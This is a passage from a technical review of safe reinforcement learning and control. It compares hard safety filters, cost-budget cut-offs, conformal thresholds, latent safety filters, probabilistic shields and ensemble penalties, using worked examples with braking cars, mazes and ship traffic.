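| 2 | 9 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

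Using value alone selects plan 1, and using the penalty alone selects plan 2. If SAGE first keeps the half of the plans with the lowest energy, plans 3 and 4 remain, and it selects plan 3.

In this example the cut-off may have removed a good plan, since plan 2 has only slightly more energy than plan 3. The cut-off is more useful when the value model makes a large error. If plan 1 had a value of 20, its penalised score would be 15.5 and the penalty alone would select it, but the cut-off removes it whatever its value. A milder cut-off that kept three of the four plans would also remove plan 1 but leave plan 2 with the highest score. Lu and colleagues use a mild cut-off that keeps 40 of 50 plans, with a penalty weight of 0.1.

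*Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* penalises maze paths that overlap a wall but has no cut-off, so such a path can still be selected if its value is overestimated by more than the penalty. The penalty requires a map of the walls, whereas SAGE learns its energy from the log.

SAGE's threshold depends on the plans available. It passes 40 of 50 plans and discards 10, even if all 50 are impossible or all 50 are sound. The planner therefore always has a plan to carry out and needs no backup policy, but a plan that passes may be impossible.

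### Results on D4RL

Lu and colleagues tested SAGE on 18 tasks from D4RL, an offline control benchmark whose tasks have no safety costs. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert, though a controller can exceed 100. The table compares SAGE with the same kind of planner that chooses by value alone.

| Tasks | Value alone | SAGE | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 82.9 | 84.4 | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.0) |
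| Robot arm in a kitchen (2) | 81.8 | 85.6 | 3.8 (3.2 to 4.3) |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 81.6 | 84.5 | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.3) |
| Point in a maze (3) | 161.6 | 163.1 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) |

The average gain over all tasks was 2.1 points, and computing time rose by 6.8%. Most of the kitchen gain came from one task, where the score rose from 90.0 to 96.6. The intervals reflect variation over 500 test episodes per task, not how much the results would change if the networks were trained again. On the walking and running tasks, planning with SAGE scored lower than a diffusion policy that chooses single actions, which averaged 89.1.

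Both parts of the selection rule worked best at moderate settings. When SAGE kept too few plans, it discarded some with high rewards. When it kept all of them, the results approached those of ranking by value alone, which suggests that most of the gain came from the cut-off rather than the small penalty. A very large penalty weight made SAGE choose plans that were easy to predict over plans with high reward. Lu and colleagues chose the settings for the main results using logged data and sampled plans, without test runs, so a designer with only logged data could do the same.

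### Plausible plans can still be unsafe

SAGE screens out physically implausible plans but does not check safety limits. Its energy can even favor an unsafe plan over a safe one. Suppose the braking car is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the log is the earlier one of gentle braking. A plan to brake gently matches the log, so it has a low energy, but the car needs 20 m to stop and hits the wall. Full braking would stop the car in time, but may have a high energy because no logged driver braked that hard.

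Lu and colleagues object to hard feasibility filters because they can be too conservative, fail when the model is wrong and scale poorly. Hard and soft methods differ on these three points, but the SAGE experiments settle none of them because they do not measure safety violations or include a hard safety filter. A designer could add a safety check to the selection step, such as a learned viability filter, which predicts whether a plan leads to failure.

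*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a driving planner. The check is deliberately narrow, rejecting only plans that leave the drivable area or lead to an imminent collision, given the predicted movements of other road users. A learned score then ranks the remaining plans by progress, comfort and less immediate risks. Because the check is absolute, it can reject every plan, in which case the car carries out a fixed fallback manoeuvre. In six simulated test settings, the planner averaged 85.6 points, compared with 84.3 for the better of two planners that Pei and colleagues retrained under the same conditions.

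Their experiments also show how much the selection step matters. With a simpler selector based on imitation, a better plan generator raised the score of the best available plan from 90.33 to 91.36, but the score of the chosen plan fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The gap between the best available plan and the chosen one reflects both good plans that the hard check rejects and mistakes in ranking the others, so it does not show how much the hard check alone lowers the score.

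### A cut-off for an average cost limit

In March 2026, Brahmanage and Kumar combined the two approaches in a different way. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, uses a cut-off to enforce a soft constraint, the limit $\ell$ on expected total cost. The controller tracks a remaining budget $b$ and may choose an action only if

$$Q_c^*(s,a) \le b,$$

where $Q_c^*(s,a)$ is the least expected future cost after taking action $a$, assuming that the controller then does everything it can to keep costs low. For example, if a shortcut leads to a cost of at least 3, the controller may take it with a budget of 5 but not with a budget of 2. Among the allowed actions it maximises reward, without a multiplier.

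If the dynamics are deterministic, the budget update simply subtracts the cost just incurred:

$$b' = \frac{b - c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The rule divides the unspent budget by $\gamma$ because later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unspent budget of 9.9 covers a cost of 10 at the next step. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in a deterministic system, a deterministic policy meets the cost limit if and only if it takes only actions the rule allows. The rule is therefore the counterpart, for a cost limit, of the most permissive filter for a hard constraint.

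### Luck and the remaining budget

Exact tracking fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 5 and there is no discounting. An action has no immediate cost, but leads with equal probability to a good state with a minimum future cost of 0 or a bad state with a minimum future cost of 10. The minimum expected cost is 5, so the action is allowed, and the budget stays at 5 in both states. In the bad state, every action leads to a cost of at least 10, so none is allowed, and the run costs 10 even if the controller picks the lowest-cost action. In the good state, the controller may incur a cost of 5 by choosing more rewarding actions. The average cost can therefore reach 7.5, which exceeds the limit of 5.

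Brahmanage and Kumar replace the update with

$$b' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{b - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_c^*(s')$ is the least expected future cost from the next state. In the example, the budget becomes 10 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, with an average of 5. The new budget always covers the least possible cost, so at least one action is always allowed, and only the surplus carries over from step to step. The starting budget also varies with the starting state, in such a way that its average equals $\ell$.

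To see why the limit holds, suppose the expected cost from the next state onward is at most $b'$. The expected cost from the present state is then at most

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b'] = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c^*(s')] + b - Q_c^*(s,a) = b,$$

because $Q_c^*(s,a)$ equals $c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c^*(s')]$. Applying this to runs of one step, then two, and so on shows that the average cost stays within $\ell$, provided that some policy can meet the limit.

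The new rule forbids some policies that would meet the limit. With a budget of 7 in the example, the next budget is 12 in the bad state and 2 in the good one. The rule therefore forbids a policy that uses 14 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, even though it averages 7. In a small grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the best policy, the loss of reward was small and shrank as the movements became less random.

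The limit remains soft despite the cut-off. In the example, the limit is 5, but an unlucky run has a cost of 10, and the method raises that run's budget to allow it.

### Training and running the policy

The offline version, BCRL, first learns $Q_c^*$ and $V_c^*$ from the log, ignoring rewards. Like FISOR, it uses an expectile to avoid evaluating unlogged actions. It then gives each logged step a random budget that is at least the estimated cost of the logged action, and calculates the budget for the next step. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains a policy to maximise reward, with the budget as part of the state. Every logged step remains usable, and one policy can be used with many cost limits.

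The controller that Brahmanage and Kumar tested differs from the one in the proof. DSRL measures undiscounted cost over runs of fixed length $H$, so at step $t$ the controller recalculates its budget from the total cost so far, $C_t$:

$$b_t = \frac{\ell - C_t}{H - t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This formula spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps and converts it to a discounted total. With a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the initial budget is about 2. The formula subtracts actual costs, so luck affects the budget again and the proof no longer applies.

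BCRL also has no explicit check on actions at run time. It relies on the policy to imitate training data in which every action has a large enough budget. If a run incurs too much cost, the budget can fall below any in the training data for that state. The version for known dynamics then switches to the lowest-cost action, but the offline version has no such rule.

### Results on DSRL and in the Singapore Strait

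Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on all 38 DSRL tasks at the benchmark's standard cost limits. The table lists average reward, then average normalised cost. CAPS trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 38 |
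| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 34 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 | 20 |

BCRL passed every task, and its clearest gain in reward over CAPS was on MetaDrive. But on two tasks where a car has to press buttons, its reward was below that of the worst logged run. LSPC's low number of passes is partly due to how its policies were chosen. Brahmanage and Kumar tested the final policy from each training run, whereas LSPC's original results came from the best of many policies tested during training. When Brahmanage and Kumar also used the best policies, LSPC exceeded the limit on only one task, with a normalised cost of 1.01. The results for final policies are more relevant to a designer who has only a log.

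Each pass is based on an average over three cost limits and three training runs, so a method could fail at a strict limit and still pass because it did well at a loose one. On one button task, BCRL's normalised cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some individual results must have been several times the limit.

The choice of budget update made little difference to safety in these tests, although in theory it matters a great deal. Policies trained with exact tracking also passed all 38 tasks, perhaps because both versions use the same formula at run time. On MetaDrive, which is deterministic, exact tracking earned more reward (0.69 against 0.48), and Brahmanage and Kumar used it for the results in the table.

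The accuracy of the cost estimate mattered more. On two tasks where a car drives in circles, stopping the cost estimate's training at 20% raised normalised cost from about 0.5 to more than 2.4. The effect was minor on the other four tasks, but Brahmanage and Kumar describe it as minor overall. The expectile also mattered. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased normalised cost on a ball-running task from 0.07 to 3.09. On a drone task, the same change lowered cost but cut reward from 0.58 to 0.16. BCRL therefore has no multiplier to tune, but it needs a well-trained cost estimate and a carefully chosen expectile.

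The maritime test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The controlled ship earned a reward for reaching its destination and incurred a cost at each step that brought it within 555 m of another vessel. The other ships followed their recorded routes. The table shows results for the busiest fifth of the scenarios.

| Controller | Time within 555 m of another ship | Destination reached | Average distance from the recorded route |
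|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |

Of the learned controllers, BCRL reached its destination most often, but CAPS and LSPC spent less time close to other ships. The evidence for safety is limited because a distance below 555 m does not necessarily mean a collision was near, and the replayed ships could not react to the controlled one.

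### What each combination inherits

Like a hard filter, SAGE protects against overrated rewards, because it cannot choose a plan that the cut-off has removed, however high the plan's estimated value. It also shares the main drawback of hard filters, which is that they discard good plans. Its penalty lets it distinguish between the plans that pass, but the weight has to suit the scale of the value model, as in any penalty method. Like other penalty methods, SAGE always has a plan to execute, but this means giving up the guarantee that an absolute threshold could provide.

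Like a filter, budget-conditioned reachability separates safety from reward, so a designer who changes the reward can keep the cost estimates and retrain only the policy. It also depends, as filters do, on accurate estimates near the threshold. Like a soft constraint, it can trade some cost for reward, and individual runs can still be very bad. A designer who must prevent every crash would do better to apply the cut-off to a safety value, because a limit of zero on a learned cost estimate would forbid almost every action.

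## Why filters refuse safe actions and what that costs

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter that rejects only unsafe actions does not reduce the achievable reward, so filtering does not have to be conservative. Real filters also reject safe actions, however, and Lu and colleagues make the common complaint that hard filters are too conservative. A filter may reject safe actions because its designer added a margin for the worst case, judged safety by a weak backup policy, had too little data, or set a strict threshold. It may also work from a representation in which safe and unsafe states look the same.

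### Margins for the worst case

A filter can refuse a safe action because its learned safety value overestimates the danger, or pass an unsafe one because the value underestimates it. Most designers prefer the first error, so they add a margin. For the braking car, a margin of 1 m raises the required distance at 10 m/s from 10 m to 11 m.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a margin in a simulated encounter between two aircraft, one evading and one pursuing. The method trains the safety network to err mostly on the side of caution. The encounter has only three state variables, so a grid calculation could supply the correct feasible set for comparison. ConDR wrongly rejected 0.71% of the feasible states, compared with 0.59% for DeepReach, a standard network without the margin. It wrongly accepted 0.09% of the infeasible states, compared with 0.22% for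 DeepReach.

This small amount of extra caution had a large effect when the networks served as filters. Under direct pursuit from starting states known to be feasible, 4.6% of DeepReach runs ended in a collision, compared with none of the ConDR runs. Both filters intervened on about 5.5% of steps. A stricter threshold also eliminated collisions for the networks without the margin, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

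A fair comparison of conservatism therefore fixes the share of unsafe states that each filter accepts, then measures how much of the state space it refuses. When both networks accepted at most 1% of the unsafe states, ConDR refused 8.82% of the state space and DeepReach refused 9.00%. The true unsafe region covers 8.63%. In a six-variable version of the encounter, the two networks were about equal, so ConDR's advantage is not general.

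These counts treat the worst-case feasible set as ground truth. That set assumes that the other aircraft always steers towards a collision, so refusing a state that would be safe near an ordinary pilot counts as correct. The counts therefore exclude unnecessary refusals caused by this assumption.

### Judging an action by its backup

General methods for constructing barrier functions often produce small safe sets, which limits what the controller can do, according to *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026). Adding a backup policy enlarges the set, but only to the states from which that policy succeeds.

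Even with a good backup policy, a filter refuses actions needlessly if it requires that policy to work too soon. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter on the way to the goal is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy drives the robot into it. One filter checked whether the robot could still reach shelter after following its task controller for another 0.1 s. This filter sent the robot back whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached the goal.

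A filter called gatekeeper uses the same backup policy but searches up to 10 s ahead for a later moment when switching to it would be safe. It kept the robot in the pocket for the obstacle's first pass and then let it drive to the goal. Gatekeeper let the task controller act on 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% for the filter that looked one step ahead and 28.8% for a barrier filter built on the same backup policy. In a highway simulation with a clear lane ahead, the figures were 100%, 67.5% and 60.8%. Refusing too early ruined the robot's task, but on the highway it only caused unnecessary lane changes, and the car reached its goal with all three filters.

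The share of steps left to the task controller is an imperfect measure of how conservative a filter is, because even a good filter has to override unsafe proposals. Gatekeeper's advantage also requires a model that correctly predicts the obstacle's movements for several seconds.

### Sparse data

Many offline methods treat actions missing from the log as dangerous. *Conservative control barrier functions*, from *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025), add a training term that penalises optimistic safety estimates for out-of-distribution states. The filters therefore steer away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. This had little effect on performance in the simulations, but the effect depends on whether the task requires leaving the data. Trained on the log of gentle braking, such a filter would keep the car at least 20 m from the wall at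 10 m/s, twice the distance it needs.

Removing this caution can be worse than refusing some safe actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* tested filters trained on progressively fewer random runs. The smaller datasets contained a larger share of safe states, so the model became less certain near the unsafe region and less accurate at recognising failures. A filter that ignored this uncertainty became unreliable, while one that treated unfamiliar states as failures remained robust. Refusing unfamiliar actions is a reasonable response to missing data, and collecting data closer to the boundary of the unsafe region is the way to reduce these refusals.

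### Calibrated thresholds

Most learned filters give each proposed action a danger score and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Conformal calibration is a standard way to choose $\tau$. The designer takes $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training, computes their scores, and picks the largest share $\delta$ of unsafe actions that the filter may miss. The threshold is then the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

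$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n+1) \rfloor .$$

A new unsafe action passes only if its score is below $\tau$, which puts it among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$ scores. If it comes from the same source as the held-out unsafe actions, it is equally likely to take any rank, so it passes with probability at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\delta$. Because $k$ must be at least 1, setting $\delta$ to 2% requires at least 49 held-out unsafe actions, and setting it to 0.2% requires at least 499.

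This can be hard to satisfy when every example is a failure. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes it easier for classifiers that compare a state with its nearest recorded neighbours. A closed formula lets the same examples serve for both training and calibration. To provide them, a person only has to stop each run when it becomes unsafe.

Calibration sets the threshold without using safe actions. Even a random score would meet a limit of accepting 2% of unsafe actions, but the filter would then refuse about 98% of safe ones. For a given limit, the share of safe actions refused depends on how well the score separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

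A stricter threshold is also not always safer. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) found that safety did not improve steadily as thresholds tightened. Chance may explain part of this, since each setting had only 50 trials. Another likely reason is that the backup policy had trained mainly on states where the task controller was about to enter the unsafe region. A stricter filter switched to that policy earlier, in states where it had little training.

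### When safe and unsafe states look alike

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed how missing information leads a filter to refuse actions. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. One filter used a world model based on camera images, and the other used a world model that also included data from a touch sensor on the gripper. The researchers calibrated both filters on 50 recorded spills to miss at most about 12% of spills.

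The camera model often failed to predict a spill, so its filter had to refuse any motion with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more. For the filter with touch, this threshold could be 24%. When the bottle was full, each filter let the robot pour in 14% of 50 trials, so the two were equally safe. When it was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera filter refused 82% of pours, about twice the 40% refused by the filter with touch.

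In that experiment, the camera could not capture the relevant information. A world model's encoder can also discard information that the camera did record. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent, a filter that uses only the latent must treat them the same way.

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) measure the loss by the fiber defect, which is how much true safety can vary among states that share a latent. Suppose an encoder keeps a car's speed and distance but drops whether the road is wet. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop on a dry road and 12.5 m on a wet one. The filter must require 12.5 m in both cases, so the defect is 2.5 m. At 20 m/s, the defect is 10 m.

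Sometimes no margin is large enough. In the paper's example, a hidden quantity grows without limit and makes the state more dangerous, but never affects anything the encoder keeps. Two runs can then produce identical latents forever, although only one stays safe. No monitor that reads only the latents and actions can tell them apart, even if the latent model predicts perfectly. A finite margin can be enough if the hidden quantity decays on its own or the danger it causes levels off.

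### Counting the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a true measure of safety, which a log may not contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) replaces it with a count of logged transitions. Each transition has a latent, an action and a label. The label is "hazard" if the action, followed by the backup policy, leads to a failure, and "safe" otherwise.

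Two logged transitions almost never have exactly the same latent, so the method groups similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. For example, suppose a log has 100 safe transitions and 21 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 20 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole must refuse both to avoid every logged hazard, so it also refuses 60% of the safe transitions.

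The general proof uses the same count. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell where $b_j \ge 1$, so the share of safe transitions it refuses is at least

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

which is the overlap. Refusing exactly these cells reaches the bound, so no filter of this kind can do better.

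In the example, half of the refusals are due to the single hazard in cell B. If the designer accepts that hazard, the filter needs to refuse only cell C. Refusals fall from 60% to 30%, and the filter misses 1 of the 21 hazards, or about 5%. A few hazards that lie among safe actions can cause many of the unnecessary refusals under a strict threshold.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells, ranging from 100% with one cell for the whole log to zero with a separate cell for every transition. Comparing representations by overlap is therefore fair only at the same resolution. The bound does not apply to a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell.

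### The maze experiment

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested the idea on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block sits at a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. The log contains 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and about 17% of these actions are hazardous.

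The researchers compared three representations:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with predicting the safety label added to its training.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety, which leaves the planner's world model unchanged.

With 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained latent and 44–46% for the safety latent. Finer and coarser cells changed these figures, but the safety latent always had by far the lowest overlap.

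The researchers then trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated each classifier on 598 held-out hazards. All three filters missed about 2% of hazards on new logged data. The table shows the share of safe actions they refused at this miss rate and at others. The last row gives results for a reference filter that reads the block's position directly from the simulator.

| Representation | 0.2% misses | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
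|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained latent | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Safety latent | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Full state | 60.0% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 16.3% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

The representation matters most when the limit on misses is strict. At a 20% limit the filters refuse nearly equal shares of safe actions, but at 0.2% the planner latent's filter refuses more than twice as many as the safety latent's. The full state contains everything needed to recognise a hazard, so a perfect classifier using it would refuse no safe actions. Its filter refuses 25.9% of them at the 2% limit, which must be due to classifier error, and some of the refusals on the latents probably are too.

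To check whether each latent kept the block's position, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position. The same action was hazardous in one scene of each pair and safe in the other. The planner latent's filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The jointly trained latent's filter was right about both scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the safety latent's filter in 86%.

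Finally, the same planner ran with each filter at the 2% level. The goal was reachable in 109 of 150 episodes. The table gives goals reached and stops as shares of those 109, and contacts as shares of all 150. An episode counts as stopped if it ended after 60 actions without reaching the goal or touching anything.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
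| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the filter removed most contacts and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. With the other two latents, the planner reached about half as many. The comparison is slightly uneven because the safety latent's filter used a different classifier in this test, which was trained together with the encoder. That classifier refused 19.4% of safe logged actions instead of 16.1%, so it did not make the filter more permissive.

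The share of logged safe actions a filter refuses poorly predicts the loss in performance. The planner reached 74% of its goals with the full-state filter, which refused 26% of these actions, but only 39% with the planner-latent filter, which refused 30%. Which actions a filter refuses evidently matters more than how many. If it refuses the only way round a corner, the ball stops there for the rest of the episode.

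The safety latent's filter also allowed contact in more episodes than the other two latent filters, about 7% compared with 4% and 1%. If any contact were unacceptable, the filter with the fewest goals reached would be the best of the three. The results come from one maze and one type of world model, and the researchers trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each.

### What the 2% guarantee leaves out

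The guarantee covers hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner searches for actions that lead to the goal, so it may encounter different kinds of hazards. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) makes the same point about policies that change over time, since each update changes the situations the system encounters. Its method widens the safety margin to account for this shift, which makes the controller more cautious.

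The 2% is also an average over all hazards. In the maze, the planner latent's filter missed 1.8% of hazards overall but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The safety latent's filter missed 2.9% of the hazards caused by the block. A designer who looked only at the overall figure would not notice that the planner latent's filter missed these hazards much more often.

The level applies to one action at a time, and misses add up over a run. If each unsafe proposal passes with an independent probability of 2%, the probability that at least one of 50 passes is

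$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

Real misses are not independent, because when a planner keeps proposing similar actions, the filter may refuse them every time or repeatedly miss them because of the same blind spot. The danger is greatest for a planner that samples many plans and executes the highest-scoring one that the filter accepts. If 50 of its plans are unsafe, a single miss can lead it to execute one, since an unsafe shortcut may well have the highest score. The experiment did not test this because the maze planner submitted only one plan at a time.

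Keeping the total risk over 50 independent proposals at 2% would require a risk level of about 0.04% per proposal. Calibrating a filter to that level would take roughly 2,500 held-out hazards. Even at the looser level of 0.2%, the filters in the maze refused between 28% and 67% of safe actions. Thresholds that adapt during use, as in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), control the average risk over time, which does not limit the risk in any single run.

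### Tolerating a small probability of failure

A designer could try to reduce refusals by allowing a small probability of failure. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied shields, which are filters for finite-state systems, assuming that the designer knows every transition probability. If the allowed probability of failure is zero, one shield can make every policy safe without interfering with any policy that is already safe. But they proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system where no shield can do both.

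In their example, the system goes left or right with equal probability, and the limit on failure is 50%. Each side offers a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side fails half the time, which meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. If the system has gone left and the policy proposes the fatal action, the shield should allow it only if the policy would have chosen the harmless action on the right, which the shield cannot observe. A shield that allows the fatal action on both sides is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks it on either side interferes with a safe policy.

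A shield must therefore assume something about how the agent would behave on the path it did not take. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour there. It is always safe, but in the tests it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour and may exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues compromise by deciding in advance where to allow risk, for example by allowing the fatal action on the left but never on the right. They build such shields from logged behaviour, adding one recorded choice at a time as long as the total risk stays within the limit.

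The gain varied greatly between tasks. In a simulated drone delivery, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% probability of failing. A zero-risk shield allowed 21% of the agent's actions. The shield built from logs allowed 66% with a risk limit of 20%, but only 22% with a limit of 1%. For an agent that acted at random in the same task, the shield built from logs allowed no more actions than the zero-risk shield, even with the 20% limit.

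The theorem applies to cut-offs that enforce a limit above zero. It does not count against hard constraints, which set the limit at zero, because that is the only limit at which full safety and full permissiveness are always compatible. With a cost of 1 for failure, Brahmanage and Kumar's budget rule would forbid the fatal action on both sides of the example, although allowing it on one side would meet the limit.

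### How to settle the question

None of these experiments compares a hard filter with a soft penalty at the same rate of violations, so they cannot show whether rejection itself lowers performance. A test in the maze could use the same danger score as a cut-off in one planner and as a penalty in another. Running the first with several thresholds and the second with several weights would show how many goals each reaches at a given rate of contacts. If the penalty reached more goals at every rate, the cut-off would be the cause of the lower performance, but if the two were equal, the cause would be the score. The existing results suggest that it is the score, because changing the encoder and its classifier raised the share of goals reached from 39% to 72% while the rule for refusing actions stayed the same.

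The test should also simulate each proposal that the filter refuses, to check whether it was unsafe. This would measure how conservative the filter is on the planner's own actions instead of random ones. The test would need many more episodes than the 150 in the maze experiment, where a contact rate of 1% means one or two contacts. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% with the usual statistical confidence takes about 2,300 episodes for each controller.

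## What happens when the dynamics model is wrong

In the earlier wet-road example, a filter built for braking of 5 m/s² intervenes too late because the road allows only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car starts braking 10 m from the wall and hits it at about 4.5 m/s. Lu and colleagues criticise hard filters for this kind of failure, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer penalties, because a penalty computed from the same model gives no warning either.

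Suppose the model assumes braking of $\hat b$ but the car can achieve only $b$. If the controller brakes at the last moment the model allows, from speed $v$, the car reaches the wall at

$$v_{\text{wall}} = v\sqrt{1 - b/\hat b}.$$

A controller that brakes from 10 m/s at the last possible moment hits the obstacle at 1 m/s if its brakes are 1% weaker than expected, at 3.2 m/s if they are 10% weaker, and at 4.5 m/s if they are 20% weaker. Small errors therefore do disproportionate harm to such a controller, whether a filter forces it to brake or a large penalty makes braking the best choice.

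### Five models instead of one

A designer who doubts a single model can train several on the same log and compare their predictions. Suppose five models estimate the car's maximum braking at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 m/s². From 10 m/s, the predicted stopping distances are 12.5, 11.1, 10, 9.1 and 8.3 m. If the controller proposes coasting until the car is 10.5 m from the wall, two of the five models predict a crash.

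A strict rule excludes any action that at least one model predicts will lead to a crash, so it excludes coasting. A penalty equal to the average predicted crash cost subtracts 40% of the cost of a crash from the value of coasting, so the controller coasts if it gains more than that by doing so. If the cost of a crash is 100 points, the controller coasts for a gain of 41 points and brakes for a gain of 39.

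The table shows what happens when the car starts braking at different distances.

| Full braking starts at | Real braking 5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m (strict rule) | stops 2.5 m short | stops 1.4 m short | stops at the wall | hits at 3.5 m/s |
| 10.5 m (penalty, if the gain is large enough) | stops 0.5 m short | hits at 2.3 m/s | hits at 4.0 m/s | hits at 5.1 m/s |
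| 10 m (single model of 5 m/s²) | stops at the wall | hits at 3.2 m/s | hits at 4.5 m/s | hits at 5.5 m/s |

The strict rule prevents a crash as long as the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more, but it makes the car stop 2.5 m early on a dry road. A large enough penalty for crashing would also make the car brake at 12.5 m. If the car could then brake at only 3.5 m/s², it would crash just as hard under the penalty as under the strict rule.

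A penalty makes better use of weak evidence. If one model out of fifty predicts a crash, the strict rule still forbids the action, while the penalty is only 2% of what it would be if all fifty predicted one. But the share of models that predict a crash is not the probability of a crash. On a road that allows braking at no more than 4 m/s², a crash from 10.5 m is certain, although only two models in five predict it.

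### MOReL and MOPO

Two methods from 2020 turned disagreement between models into a training rule, one with a cut-off and one with a penalty. Both train a policy on simulated runs from learned dynamics models. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, compares the models' predictions of the next state. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, if the largest difference between two predictions exceeds a threshold, the simulated run enters a permanent halt state with a negative reward. *MOPO* (2020) lets the run continue but reduces the reward:

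$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the models' uncertainty about the next state and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

Later work suggests that MOReL and MOPO differ less than they first seemed to. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the two methods work similarly. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOPO gets its best results from simulated runs only 0.5% to 1% as long as a real episode, so it also depends on stopping early. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the published code with the papers and found no halt state in MOReL's code. The original scores therefore cannot show whether stopping or penalising works better.

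In MOPO's own tests, however, penalties based on either ensemble disagreement or predicted variance did much better than no penalty. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced MOPO with a four-legged robot and found that a stronger penalty lowered the reward predicted by the model but brought it closer to the reward in the simulator.

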